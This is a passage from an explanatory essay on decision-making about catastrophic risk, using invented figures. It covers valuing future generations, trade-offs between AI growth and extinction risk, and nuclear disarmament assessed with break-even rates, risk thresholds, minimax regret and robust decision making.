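Shulman and Thornley advise governments to leave the largest multipliers, those for the loss of future generations, out of their calculations. They argue that treating this loss as overwhelmingly bad would require a government to cut pensions and medical care for minute reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept. They suggest counting what citizens are willing to pay for the distant future instead. At $5 a year per American, this would come to $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges from which a few survivors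 could later rebuild.

They also expect the extra spending to achieve little. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance lowers the risk to 0.5%, but a second measure that halves the other chance removes only another 0.25 percentage points. Their expectation is plausible if ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the best measures. Someone who cares about future generations can accept the policy and still give them more weight than $5 a year implies.

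### When reducing one risk raises another

The calculations so far assume that spending on one danger leaves the others unchanged. Baum gives several examples where that is false. Nuclear power can slow global warming but also help more countries build nuclear weapons. Restricting AI could prevent a catastrophe but also delay technologies that would prevent others.

Jones (2025) calculates the acceptable risk in a similar choice, where AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income loses its value faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even these more cautious people should accept about 25%, because they count death from cancer and death from AI as the same loss. This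 last result depends on treating extinction as a sum of separate deaths, an assumption that Lashkari questions and that leaves out the loss of future generations.

Nuclear disarmament is the clearest case. Baum observes that its supporters stress how terrible a nuclear war would be, while its opponents stress how many wars nuclear weapons prevent. Both can be right. What matters is the product of frequency and harm, and disarmament breaks even when

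λ_N × H_N = λ_C × H_C.

Here λ_N is the yearly chance of a major war in a world with nuclear weapons and H_N is the number of deaths it would cause, while λ_C and H_C are the same quantities in a world without them.

Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear-armed states have a 0.5% chance each year of a major war that would kill 1 billion people. The expected toll is 5 million deaths a year. If a major conventional war would kill 50 million, disarmament saves lives on average as long as such wars happen less than once every ten years. The two world wars began between 1900 and 1945, a rate of a little over 4% a year, which is well below that 10% threshold.

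Suppose instead that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.1% and that it would kill 500 million people. The expected toll is then 500,000 a year, and the break-even rate for conventional wars falls to 1% a year. If conventional wars became as frequent as they were in the early twentieth century, disarmament would be the much worse choice. Published estimates of the chance and death toll of nuclear war vary enough to include both sets of figures.

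Disarmed states could also rebuild their weapons during a war. If each conventional war has a one-in-ten chance of this, and it would kill another 500 million people, the expected death toll per war rises from 50 million to 100 million. The break-even rate in the first example then drops from 10% to 5%, only slightly above the rate of the early twentieth century. Baum once concluded that rapid disarmament would reduce the total risk because a nuclear winter would be so severe. He later wrote that he was no longer convinced, partly because his analysis had left out how civilisation might develop in the long run.

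### Choosing without a single probability

When the evidence doesn't show which of these estimates is right, policymakers can still choose a policy without calculating a single expected loss. The next table compares three policies under two views of deterrence, again with invented figures. If deterrence is fragile, nuclear weapons often fail to prevent war. If it is strong, they usually succeed, and removing them would bring back frequent conventional wars. For simplicity, the table assumes that every war of a given kind kills the same number of people.

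| Policy | Deaths per war | Yearly chance if deterrence is fragile | Expected deaths a year | Yearly chance if deterrence is strong | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present arsenals | 1 billion | 0.5% | 5.0 million | 0.05% | 0.5 million |
| Cut them deeply | 300 million | 0.6% | 1.8 million | 0.3% | 0.9 million |
| Disarm completely | 50 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 5% | 2.5 million |

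A limit on tolerable risk rules out any policy that exceeds it, as risk thresholds for AI would. Suppose the limit is a 0.2% yearly chance of a war that kills at least 500 million people. Present arsenals fail if deterrence is fragile, and the other two policies pass. Such a rule is easy to state and enforce, but it leaves out all harm below that death toll. If the threshold were 100 million deaths, deep cuts would fail as well and only disarmament would remain, although with strong deterrence disarmament leads to nearly three times as many deaths as deep cuts. A very strict limit may rule out every policy. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites work by Tonn, who found that our obligations to future generations make only extremely small risks of extinction acceptable. No policy in the table could be shown to meet such a limit.

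A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best one available, and minimax regret means choosing the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. If deterrence is fragile, disarmament is best, and keeping present arsenals leads to 4 million more deaths a year. If deterrence is strong, keeping them is best, and disarmament leads to 2 million more deaths a year. Deep cuts are never best, but they lead to at most 0.8 million more deaths a year than the best policy, so they have the smallest maximum regret.

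Minimax regret ignores evidence about how likely each case is. If there were good evidence that deterrence is strong, with only a 1% chance that it is fragile, the method would still lead to deep cuts, with about 360,000 more expected deaths a year than under present arsenals. Adding a policy that nobody would adopt can also change the result, because regret is measured against the best alternative in each case.

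Lashkari mentions a related rule for people who dislike uncertain probabilities, which is to assume the worst probability in the plausible range. Here it also favours deep cuts, but the result depends mostly on who sets the range. Jones considers initial risks of up to 2%, and a planner who used only the 2% figure in his model would spend 23.2% of GDP instead of 15.8%.

A less drastic approach is to calculate expected losses for many different probabilities and look for a policy that does well across most of them. Researchers at RAND developed a version called robust decision making, which uses many computer runs to find the conditions under which a plan fails. In the example, deep cuts have the lowest expected death toll whenever the chance that deterrence is fragile is between about 11% and 67%. An official who puts that chance at 20% and one who puts it at 60% could therefore both support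 deep cuts without settling their disagreement. This approach takes longer, and the analyst still has to choose the range of inputs and decide what counts as doing well.

This last approach is the most useful for disarmament because it shows which disagreements matter. The example favours deep cuts largely because of an assumption that, when deterrence is fragile, they would raise the chance of war only from 0.5% to 0.6% a year. But a small arsenal is easier to destroy in a surprise attack, so it might tempt an enemy to strike first. If the chance of war rose above 1% a year, minimax regret would favour disarmament over deep cuts. Whether small arsenals invite attack is a narrower question than how likely nuclear war is, and military analysts can study it by working out how many weapons would survive a first strike.
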